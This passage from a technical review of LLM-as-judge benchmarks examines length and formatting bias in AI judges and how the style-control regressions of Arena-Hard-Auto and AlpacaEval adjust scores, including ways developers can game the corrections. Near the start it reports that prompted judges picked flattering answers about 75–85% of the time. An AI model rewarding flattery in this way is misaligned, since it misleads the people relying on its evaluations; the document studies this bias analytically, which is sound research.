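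The models also differed from people on other features. Averaged over all five, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The prompted judges disagreed with people most often about length and vagueness, and they chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split. Arena voters generally favor longer answers, but people can like detail and still dislike padding, and the longer versions here said the same thing in more words.

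The disagreement rates are hard to interpret because people may have no clear preference. If the human majority is close to random, any judge will disagree with it about half the time, biased or not. Comparing how often people and judges choose the longer version gives better evidence of amplification. By that measure, the *PRIMEAPE* tests found amplification in some judges and the opposite in others.

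### Conflicting measurements from 2026

Three studies measure length bias with scores that mean different things and can't be compared directly. Two of them, both from 2026, seem to disagree about whether the bias is still a problem. Norman and colleagues measured a bias below 0.011 in all 21 of their judges and argue that it has become a much smaller practical concern. *Judging the Judges* found substantial length bias in three of five judges and an even stronger preference for formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.0025 in the first study and +0.40 in the second. The third study is *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*.

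| Study | What the judges compared | Meaning of the length score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Different models' answers to MT-Bench questions | Correlation between the difference in length and the verdict | 0.0004 to 0.0103 |
| *Judging the Judges* | Shorter and longer versions of an answer | Share choosing the longer version minus share choosing the shorter | −0.12 to +0.44 |
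| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | A better answer and a worse one, before and after rewriting to make the worse one longer | Share of correct verdicts that became wrong | 11% to 74% |

A mild preference for length may not affect the verdict when one answer is clearly better, but it can decide every comparison between answers with the same content. This could explain part of the conflict, because Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers of varying quality, while *Judging the Judges* used pairs meant to be equally good.

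That may not explain correlations so close to zero. If a judge chose the longer answer 64% of the time, as people did in AlpacaEval's data, the correlation between its verdict and which answer was longer would be about 0.28. Even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if longer answers tended to be better. The pairs in MT-Bench may happen to balance out, or a few extremely long answers may dominate the calculation. Pooling the two answer orders may also have canceled the effect, as it would if the length difference kept its sign when the answers changed places.

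Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing from one set of instructions, and they suppressed the reasoning of models that normally think before answering. A score near zero also doesn't show whether these judges differ from people. MT-Bench includes human votes on the same pairs, so calculating the correlation for those votes in the same way would allow that comparison.

The length results in *Judging the Judges* are less precise. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With only 50 pairs, a score must be about 0.28 from zero to rule out chance if ties are rare, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could easily be noise. The expanded answers were supposed to add only filler, but 16 of them were shorter than the originals. In a separate test, the same judges nearly always preferred a complete answer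 to one cut to about 40% of its length, so they do favor extra length when it is useful.

The formatting preferences were larger. When the judges compared identical content in markdown and plain prose, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. The preference was generally strongest for technical and factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.00 on mathematics and +0.85 on coding, but only +0.25 on creative writing. This matters for Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0, which officially uses a Gemini 2.5 judge and consists mostly of mathematics and coding prompts.

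*Judging the Judges* treats most of this preference as bias that people don't share. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% for GPT-4o. One of the two was the study's author, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose answers with lists about nine times out of ten. Gemini's preference is much stronger than people's if the 57% figure is right, but close to ordinary taste if people generally like lists as much as the second study found. The studies used different formatting as well as different people, so a larger human test on technical answers would be needed to tell which figure is closer.

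*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* took 291 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and used a model to shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. This overturned 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 31% of o4-mini's, and 74% of those from Auto-J, an older model trained specifically to judge. Adding attractive formatting to the worse answer overturned between 12% and 62% of correct verdicts.

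Some of these reversals are probably ordinary instability, since 291 of Claude's verdicts changed from wrong to right across all the biases in the study, compared with 384 that changed from right to wrong. The test may also be too easy for strong judges, because the researchers discarded any rewritten pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the original human choice. That would remove pairs whose quality had changed, but also pairs on which the length or formatting had misled Gemini.

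Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict may weaken its preference for formatting but strengthen its preference for length. In *Judging the Judges*, step-by-step analysis lowered the formatting score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from +0.76 to +0.60 and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from +0.68 to +0.49. But it raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Arena-Hard-Auto's judge also reasons first, so tests in which the judge gives only a verdict may overstate its preference for formatting and understate its preference for length.

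## How style control adjusts the score

Style control changes only the calculation that turns the judge's verdicts into a score. It aims to estimate how the judge would have decided if both answers had had the same style. Dubois and colleagues control for length alone, while Li and colleagues control for length and formatting together. The answers and verdicts stay the same, so a developer can calculate scores with and without style control from one set of verdicts. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses Arena-Hard 2.0's built-in option to control for length and notes that the answers and the judge's decisions stay fixed.

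Style control uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if its answers matched the baseline's in style. A full set of such answers doesn't exist, so the regression relies on how the verdicts change with style from one prompt to the next. Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half the prompts, and it wins 50% of those comparisons. On the other half, its answers are twice as long and it wins 60%, so its overall win rate is 55%. If length is the only relevant difference between the two halves, the extra wins come from length, and the model would win 50% at equal length.

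### The regression in Arena-Hard-Auto

The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit explains each verdict by the strengths of the two models. Style control adds one more term:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + Z·γ)))

Z holds four numbers, each measuring how the two answers differ on one style feature, and γ holds a coefficient for each feature. Z·γ is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by its coefficient, and represents the total advantage A gets from its style.

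The fit estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together by minimizing the average cross-entropy loss. For one verdict, the loss is −ln of the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome. If the formula gives an outcome a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if that outcome occurs and 2.30 if it doesn't. Minimizing the average loss is equivalent to making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which is also the principle behind the ordinary fit.

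Two answers with the same style have Z = 0, and the style term disappears. The controlled score therefore uses the strengths alone:

controlled score = 100 / (1 + exp(−(β(model) − β(baseline))))

In the example above, the equal-length half gives a strength gap of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The other half gives ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which the fit has to attribute to length, so the controlled score is 50.

Fitting the model strengths and style coefficients together matters because some models are both better and wordier than others. A regression without the strengths would attribute some of those models' quality to length. When every model has its own strength, the length coefficient depends on whether the same model does better on prompts where its answer is longer than usual relative to the baseline's.

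Including terms for the models can greatly change the estimated effect of style. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a public arena that the French government runs, to measure how much the odds of winning rose when one answer exceeded the other by one standard deviation on a feature. Adding terms for the models lowered the increase from 29.1% to 11.0% for bold text and from 23.7% to 2.3% for average sentence length. Nearly all of the apparent advantage of long sentences came from which models wrote them.

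The fit learns the coefficient from variation within each model, then extrapolates by using it to discount the average difference in style between that model and the baseline. If a model's answers were always exactly twice as long as the baseline's, its own verdicts could not be used to determine how much of its success was due to length, because a strong model with a small length effect would fit them as well as a weak model with a large one. The coefficient would have to come from the other models in the fit.

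### Four features and how to scale them

Arena-Hard-Auto adjusts for an answer's length in tokens and for the number of markdown headers, bold elements and lists per token. LMSYS's original style control for the arena used plain counts of these elements.

Densities correlate less with length than counts do. For example, an answer with 400 tokens and four bold passages has the same density, 1%, as one with 800 tokens and eight. A regression on densities therefore treats the two answers as differing only in length, while a regression on counts also has to separate the effect of bold text from that of length.

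For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the answers divided by their total:

z = (A − B) / (A + B)

GPT-4-0314, the baseline in version 0.1, wrote 423 tokens per answer on average. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 834 when Li and colleagues told it to explain everything in as much detail as possible. The difference between these lengths, divided by their sum, is (834 − 423) / (834 + 423) = 0.327. If the two models are equally strong and their formatting is the same, an illustrative length coefficient of 1 gives the longer answer a win probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.327)), or 58%. This example leaves out a final standardization.

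The correction reverses the same calculation. If the wordier model won 60% of its comparisons, its total advantage would be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Subtracting 0.327 for length leaves 0.078, or a controlled score of 52. The real fit uses the lengths in every pair of answers instead of the two averages.

Style control subtracts the stylistic advantage before converting the score into a percentage, so the same advantage changes a score near the middle of the scale by more points than one near the top. Subtracting 0.327 lowers a score of 50 to 42, but a score of 90 only to 87. The correction can therefore look small for the top models even when their answers are as long and as heavily formatted as those of other models.

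The final standardization divides each feature by its standard deviation over all comparisons, which changes the units of the coefficients but not the predictions. If it also subtracts the average, this has no effect, because the average is already zero. The judge evaluates every pair in both orders, so each difference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Because the difference in length is divided by the sum of the lengths, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. With a coefficient of 1 and models of equal strength, the longer answer would win 50.5% of the time in the first case and 58.3% in the second. Plain subtraction would give both pairs the same value, 20.

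The formula works less well for headers and other elements that an answer may not have at all. One header against none gives a difference of 1, the maximum, and so do ten headers against none, whereas ten against five gives only 0.33 if the answers are equally long. The regression therefore gives the first header far more weight than any later one. (When neither answer has a header, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the natural convention is to count that as no difference.)

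### Length control in AlpacaEval

The arena's method adapts an earlier one, which Dubois and colleagues had developed for AlpacaEval. Their regression has three terms, for the model, the length and the instruction:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φm·tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψm − ψb)·κx]

Here logistic(t) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The model term, θm − θb, is the difference in strength and does the same job as βA − βB in Arena-Hard-Auto.

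In the length term, ΔL is the tested model's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Dubois and colleagues used tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1, because they expected additional length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient φm measures how much the judge's preference depends on length for the tested model.

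The instruction term is included because the baseline may be much better at some tasks than at others. κx is the difficulty of competing with the baseline on instruction x, and ψm − ψb is how strongly that difficulty affects the tested model.

Suppose a model has a strength advantage of 0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.5 on an instruction of neutral difficulty. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.38, and the predicted chance of winning is 64%. Doubling the extra length raises the prediction only to 66%. If the answers are equally long, the length term is zero and the prediction is 55%.

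The length-controlled win rate makes this last prediction for every instruction and takes the average:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb)·κx]

The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the tested model and the baseline turns a score of 70% into 30%. Dubois and colleagues wanted to keep both properties, and they show that any added term preserves them if it is zero for identical answers and changes sign when the two answers are swapped. Arena-Hard-Auto's feature also meets this condition.

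Simpler corrections have drawbacks. Dubois and colleagues considered dividing the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference, but the result generally no longer has the properties of a win rate. They also considered averaging the win rate on prompts where the model's answer was longer with the win rate on prompts where it was shorter, but this average becomes unstable when a model almost never writes the shorter answer.

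The regression has three coefficients for each model and one for each instruction. With 120 models and 805 instructions, that is 1,165 numbers to estimate from 96,600 comparisons. Dubois and colleagues first fit all the models together, with ψm − ψb set to 1, to estimate the difficulty of each instruction. They then hold those difficulties fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ for one model at a time, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves the published scores unchanged. Re-estimating the difficulties with each new model would make them more accurate, but the researchers did not think this was worth constantly changing the leaderboard.

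A developer could exploit a separate length coefficient by cutting off the model's answers on every instruction where it does badly and leaving the good answers at full length. The bad results would then coincide perfectly with short answers, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. To limit this, Dubois and colleagues add a weak regularization penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards.

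### Shared and separate coefficients

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Style features | Length, headers, bold text, lists | Length |
| Scale for length | Difference divided by the sum | tanh of the difference in standard deviations |
| Style coefficients | One set for all models | One for each model |
| Term for instruction difficulty | No | Yes |
| Effect of a new model on existing scores | Possible, through the shared coefficients | None |

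Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval both use the same flattening curve, tanh, to compare the lengths of two answers, A and B. Arena-Hard-Auto applies it to the ratio of the lengths, since (A − B) / (A + B) equals tanh(½·ln(A/B)), and AlpacaEval applies it to the difference. AlpacaEval therefore treats 500 against 520 tokens and 20 against 40 as equivalent, provided both pairs come from the same model's results. Which scale is better depends on how judges respond to length. The ratio seems more natural when some answers are only a few words long, and the choice matters less when all the answers are long.

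Sharing the coefficients has a larger effect. Arena-Hard-Auto pools all the models' comparisons before fitting, so a model's controlled score depends partly on the other models in the pool. In the earlier example, the wordier model won 60% of its comparisons and had a controlled score of 52. If adding new models to the fit raised the length coefficient from 1 to 1.2, that score would fall to 50, even though the model's answers and the verdicts on them stayed the same. Two papers can therefore report different style-controlled scores for the same model even if they use the same judge and baseline.

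Style coefficients vary from one set of votes to another. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model. People then compared the chatbots in two rounds of blind voting. The researchers used the arena's four-feature regression and estimated the coefficients separately for each round.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | First round | Second round |
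|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Lists | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 54% of the time under the first round's coefficients and 60% under the second's. Much of this difference could be chance, since the rounds contributed only 795 and 1,096 votes and their 95% intervals overlap on every feature. However, the preference for lists was clearly stronger in both rounds than in the 2024 arena votes, whose figure lies below both intervals. These coefficients come from human votes, but an LLM judge's could also shift when the answers come from different models.

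Shared coefficients also assume that length has the same effect for every model. Suppose longer answers win few extra comparisons for a model that pads them, but many for a model that adds useful detail. A single coefficient will fall somewhere between the two effects, so the adjustment will subtract too much from the first model's score and too little from the second's. AlpacaEval can give the two models different coefficients, but it has only 805 comparisons from which to estimate each one. In Arena-Hard-Auto, a developer who truncates bad answers has less influence on the coefficient, because every other model also contributes to it.

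### What has to be true for the correction to work

The method assumes that style can be separated from content. This is easiest to accept for bold text, since removing the markup leaves every word in place. It is harder to accept for length, because cutting an 800-token proof to 400 tokens may remove steps that the reader needs.

The regression also adds a fixed amount for each feature, whatever the task. But in the Compar:IA votes, the effect of formatting depended on the request. Zilinskas and colleagues found that more code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding prompts and 6.1% lower odds on writing prompts, with an effect close to zero across all prompts. They sorted the prompts roughly, by keyword, but the result is plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown was also much stronger in mathematics than in creative writing. A single coefficient for a mixed set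 of prompts will therefore correct too much on some and too little on others.

The adjustment also depends on which style features it includes. Arena-Hard-Auto's four leave out tone, emoji and word choice. LMArena later added emoji count and a five-level sentiment rating, from very negative to very positive, to the arena's own method because it suspected that newer models' emotional expressiveness was affecting votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a stronger association than for bold text. A score that controls only for length and markdown would still reflect a preference for any of these features, except where the missing feature tends to accompany a listed one.

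The listed features already overlapped in the 2024 arena votes, which makes their separate coefficients hard to interpret. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the increase in odds for bold text was 27.0% when they tested it by itself, 19.0% when the regression included the other formatting features, and 11.0% when they also added length and language. They conclude that none of these figures is the effect of bold text alone. The overlap affects the ranking less than the interpretation, because features that rise and fall together receive about the same total correction however the regression divides the credit among them. The score of a model with an unusual style, such as very long answers without any formatting, depends more on that division, which can be arbitrary.

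Finally, the difficulty of a prompt must not affect both the relative length of the answers and the result. This condition fails when a model writes much more than the baseline on hard prompts and also does worse on them. Difficulty alone is not a problem, because both models answer the same prompt.

Suppose that on easy prompts the two models' answers are equally long and the tested model wins 60% of the time. On hard prompts its answers are twice as long as the other model's. It would win only 40% of the hard prompts at equal length, but the judge's preference for long answers raises this to 50%. If half the prompts are hard, the raw score is 55 and the correct equal-length score is 50. In this model's results, longer answers win less often, so a regression fitted to those results alone would estimate that length lowers the chance of winning. It would therefore raise the score to 60 instead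 of lowering it to 50.

AlpacaEval's instruction term can prevent this if other models also struggle on the same instructions, because the first stage will have marked those instructions as difficult. It can't detect that an instruction is hard for one model in particular. Arena-Hard-Auto has no such term. Its prompts were filtered for difficulty, which may reduce the problem but doesn't make them equally hard.

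### When a longer answer is better because it says more

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. Their regression estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the model while holding length constant. This is the right quantity if all of the model's influence on the verdict through length is unwanted.

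Style control may also remove an advantage that a model earned. The model in the earlier example won 50% of its comparisons at equal length and 60% when its answers were twice as long. The judge may have favored length, or it may have ignored length and preferred the longer answers because they covered a case the baseline had missed. The lengths and verdicts would be the same either way, so the regression would estimate the same coefficient and lower the score from 55 to 50. Collecting more comparisons would not show which explanation is right.

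Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer, which does. In their controlled experiments, length influenced the judges through information mass. If this holds generally, much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for information, and length control removes credit for information as well as length. Removing that credit would still be right when the extra information is useless to the person who asked.

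The same doubt applies to formatting, though less strongly. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers tended to have higher ratings on Compar:IA, with a correlation of 0.60. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that voters may be responding to presentation, or stronger models may organize their answers better. Their data cannot show how much each contributes. They fitted formatting separately before adding length, because length is more likely to reflect how complete an answer is. A developer with the same concern can compare a score that controls for formatting alone with one that also controls for length.

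An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly varying the presentation while keeping the content fixed. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas run such experiments. Until there are results, they advise publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment removes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown.

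Even if every assumption holds, a controlled score does not predict ordinary arena votes, because it removes the judge's whole preference for style, including the part that voters share. Suppose the judge's length coefficient is 1, the voters' is 0.5, and their preferences are otherwise the same. The model that won 60% of its comparisons with the judge has a controlled score of 52, but voters would choose it 56% of the time because they also like its longer answers, though less than the judge does. To predict those votes, a developer would have to replace the judge's coefficient with the voters' instead of setting the style term to zero, and neither benchmark does this.

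A style-controlled benchmark score is best compared with an arena ranking that has the same kind of control. According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, and LMArena has published the ranking code, including the extension for style features. The default arena ranking therefore matches a controlled benchmark score in this respect, while an uncontrolled score is better compared with the uncontrolled ranking.

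## What style control removes and what it leaves

If style control works, a model's score should hardly change when someone asks the model for longer or more heavily formatted answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this for length on AlpacaEval, and Li and colleagues tested it for length, markdown and tone on Arena-Hard-Auto. In both tests, longer answers raised scores much less after the correction. But the correction sometimes lowered a score by more than style had raised it, and it can't adjust for traits that the regression leaves out.

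### Short and long answers on AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues collected three sets of answers from each of six models: its ordinary answers, answers it gave when told to be as detailed as possible, and answers it gave when told to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information.

| Model | Concise: raw | Controlled | Ordinary: raw | Controlled | Detailed: raw | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
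| GPT-4 Preview | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Preview's ordinary answers are the benchmark's baseline, so their win rate is 50% by definition. Changing one sentence in the request moved the model's raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Length control narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across all models, it reduced the normalized standard deviation between the three versions of the request from 25% to 10%.

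Length control worked best for GPT-4 Preview and Mixtral. It worked less well for GPT-4-0613, whose concise and detailed answers scored 13.8 points apart before length control and 12.2 points apart after it. The difference in points slightly overstates the failure, because length control also doubled this model's ordinary score, and the same advantage is worth more points nearer the middle of the scale. Moving from concise to detailed answers multiplied GPT-4-0613's odds of winning by 2.9 before length control and by 1.9 after it. For GPT-4 Preview, the factor fell from 6.1 to 1.5.

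Even after a perfect correction, the three versions might score differently, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something the user needed, and then it should lose. The table can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from such omissions.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that length still affects scores after the correction. It describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions about length. When the researchers varied the target length, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, so a developer could gain several points by finding the length that scores best. At the best setting, this small model was about level with Mistral Medium.

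One possible reason is that the regression data doesn't vary enough in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control depends on positivity, which here means that every model must produce some long and some short answers. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model lacks either kind, the paper suggests prompting it for shorter or longer answers.

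The length correction can also be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's weaker answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but length control raised it to 25.9% without the regularization penalty and to 12.2% with it. A much simpler correction, dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference, raised it by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for length control with the penalty. But the simpler correction's scores changed more when models were asked for longer or shorter answers.

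Length control also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favored length more than arena voters did. The arena ranking still reflected any preference voters had for length, so if the judge had fully shared that preference, removing it from the judge's scores should have lowered the correlation. The evidence is not strong, since the bootstrap p-value was 0.07 and length control slightly lowered the correlation in Liu and colleagues' test on newer models.

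### Five versions of three models on Arena-Hard-Auto

Li and colleagues used system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The prompts told the model to explain everything in as much detail as possible, to use as much markdown as possible, never to use markdown, or to be chatty. GPT-4-Turbo then judged all the answers as usual.

| Version | Llama 3.1 70B: raw | Controlled | Gemini 1.5 Flash: raw | Controlled | GPT-3.5-Turbo: raw | Controlled |
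|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
| Detailed | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Heavy markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 18.0 | 30.4 |
| Chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 | 17.1 | 27.3 |

(The paper's leaderboard lists Llama 3.1 70B at 55.7, so these scores are comparable with one another but not with published ones.)

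The request for detail made Llama's answers 38% longer and raised its score by nine points. With style control, the detailed version scored 1.9 points below the plain one, a difference too small to mean much. The other two models gained less from detail, and with style control their detailed versions scored 4.3 points below the plain ones. For all three models, the plain version had the highest style-controlled score.

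Style control also weakened the relationship between models' scores and their average answer lengths, lowering the Pearson correlation from 0.364 to 0.193. Li and colleagues also compared the benchmark's scores with those from a hypothetical judge that always picks the longer answer, and that correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.231.

Answer length was a poor predictor of a model's place on Arena-Hard-Auto even before style control, with a rank correlation of 0.125. After style control, the correlation was −0.025. Zero isn't obviously the right target, since better models may write longer answers because they include more useful content.

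### Signs of over-correction

The markdown-heavy version of Llama is the clearest case where style control may have overcorrected. Its system prompt tripled the density of headers and more than doubled that of bold text, but barely changed the length of the answers or the raw score. Style control then lowered this version's score by ten points and the plain version's by only 2.8.

The regression must have estimated a substantial benefit from the extra markdown. Style control lowered the score from 44.9 to 34.9, a drop of about 0.42 on the log-odds scale that the regression uses. If the content had been as good as in the plain version, the controlled score would have been 41.7, or −0.34 in log-odds. Adding 0.42 for style gives 0.08, which is a raw score of 52, but the actual raw score was 44.9. So either the content got worse by the equivalent of about seven points, or the extra markdown didn't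 bring the advantage that the regression subtracted.

The content may well have suffered, since a model prompted to use as much markdown as possible may break an explanation into fragments. The same prompt lowered the raw score of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 4.1 points and that of GPT-3.5-Turbo by 1.1, although Zhang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 Turbo usually picks the response with bold text when nothing else differs.

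But the version without markdown suggests that the regression also deducted too much for style. Going from no markdown to Llama's usual amount raised the raw score by 7.0 points, while going from the usual amount to the maximum raised it by only 0.4. The judge seems to reward some formatting but not extra formatting. Yet the regression deducted more for the second increase than for the first, about 0.30 versus 0.21 in log-odds. The answers without markdown were also 14% shorter, so formatting doesn't account for all of the 7.0-point gain.

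Both explanations are probably partly true, and these scores can't separate them. A program could add or strip the markup without changing the words, and the judge could compare the two versions. If the markdown-heavy answers did no better than the same text with ordinary formatting, the deduction would be too large.

Removing markdown by system prompt is a poor substitute for that test. Even under style control, Gemini 1.5 Flash without markdown scored 13 points below the unmodified version. Many of the benchmark's prompts ask for code, and a model that strictly obeys the instruction can't put code in a code block. Code blocks are not among the four features, so the regression can't compensate for losing them. *Judging the Judges* also tested only markdown against plain prose, and lists code blocks, tables and formal or casual wording as dimensions it did not measure.

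For length, there is better evidence that the correction removes some deserved credit. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions in several ways and used the same GPT-4-Turbo version as Arena-Hard-Auto 0.1 to judge the answers. Tripling an answer's length by repeating it lowered its win rate against the original to below 50%. Filling the answer with broad, unrelated details also lowered its win rate. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge therefore didn't reward length that added nothing, at least when the padding was this crude.

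*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own models, compared the judges' scores with human ratings of the same answers. The judges scored longer answers higher, but this association practically disappeared once the regression included the human ratings. In that data, then, the judges gave longer answers about as much extra credit as people did. This is evidence against amplified bias, but it doesn't prove that the extra credit was deserved, because the human raters may have liked length for its own sake.

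Style control can move a model a long way even when the ranking as a whole changes little. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the human votes on Compar:IA for formatting, length and language. The adjusted ratings correlated at 0.93 with the raw ones, but 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, compared with only 19 when the votes were adjusted for formatting alone. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured capability better, so a large drop under style control doesn't show that a model had been overrated.

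### Can a controlled score be gamed?

Li and colleagues tried four system prompts on three models with one judge, and none raised the style-controlled score. This result is too narrow to support their conclusion that nobody can game style-controlled scores by manipulating length or markdown. It is still useful, because adding a line to the system prompt is the easiest trick available, and it raised Llama's score by nine points before style control was applied.

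A developer who wants a higher score has more effective methods than a system prompt. Training can teach a model to add detail only where the judge rewards it. Li and colleagues tried one prompt for each style, but a developer can try dozens and keep the best, as the range of 23% to 29% on AlpacaEval illustrates. The AlpacaEval truncation test shows that a developer can also exploit the length correction instead of the judge's preferences. Arena-Hard-Auto's shared coefficients should make this harder, but the experiment didn't test it.

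The controlled scores also changed with the prompt. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, they ranged over 14 points, with the plain version scoring highest. For someone comparing two models, this matters almost as much as gaming does, because a model whose default style resembles the markdown-heavy or chatty version may score lower than its abilities justify.

### When both rankings have style control

Li and colleagues also applied style control to the arena's English hard-prompt votes and compared the result with Arena-Hard-Auto, which produced the second 98.6% in their paper. The table shows this comparison and the comparison without style control, with the number of reversed pairs calculated from Kendall's tau.

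| Arena ranking | Arena-Hard-Auto | Agreement | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | 98.6% | 96.7% | 87.4% | 12 |
| Controlled | Uncontrolled | 94.4% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 14 |
| Controlled | Controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% | 6 |

Agreement was 98.6% both when style control was applied to the benchmark and the arena and when it was applied to neither, so this figure alone doesn't show that style control helped. Agreement without style control was already so high that it could hardly improve. The agreement scores that the paper reports against the style-controlled arena ranking are all consistent with the arena separating 142 of the 190 pairs. If so, 98.6% is 140 out of 142, which means the benchmark either left two of those pairs unresolved or confidently reversed one.

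The measures that use every pair of models do show a gain. Controlling both rankings for style reduced the number of reversed pairs from 12 to 6. One explanation is that the judge and the voters weigh style somewhat differently but mostly agree on everything else. However, a difference of six pairs is small for 20 models of widely varying strength. In a later test by Liu and colleagues, style control lowered Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation with the style-controlled arena ranking from 0.905 to 0.882.

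High agreement between two controlled rankings also doesn't prove that either measures content, because both regressions subtract the effects of nearly the same features in the same way. If both subtract too much from the score of a model that writes long, useful answers, both rankings will underrate it and still agree. Comparing them can reveal a difference between the judge and the voters, but not an error shared by both corrections.

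Correcting both the benchmark and the arena ranking for length or style doesn't guarantee a good match. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a Spearman correlation of 88.1% with the style-controlled arena ranking, lower than the 90.7% for MT-Bench, which has no correction. AlpacaEval's everyday instructions are a poor match for the arena's hard prompts, however the answers are scored.

### Tone, confidence and apparent completeness

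The arena's own votes give some idea of which traits besides length and markdown matter to people.

LMArena's April 2025 post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports the results of adding tone and emoji count to the arena's own style control. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the chatbot's tone in each conversation.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
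| Emoji count | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that these wins came from users who had asked to be insulted, with requests such as "Roast me", and liked the result. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

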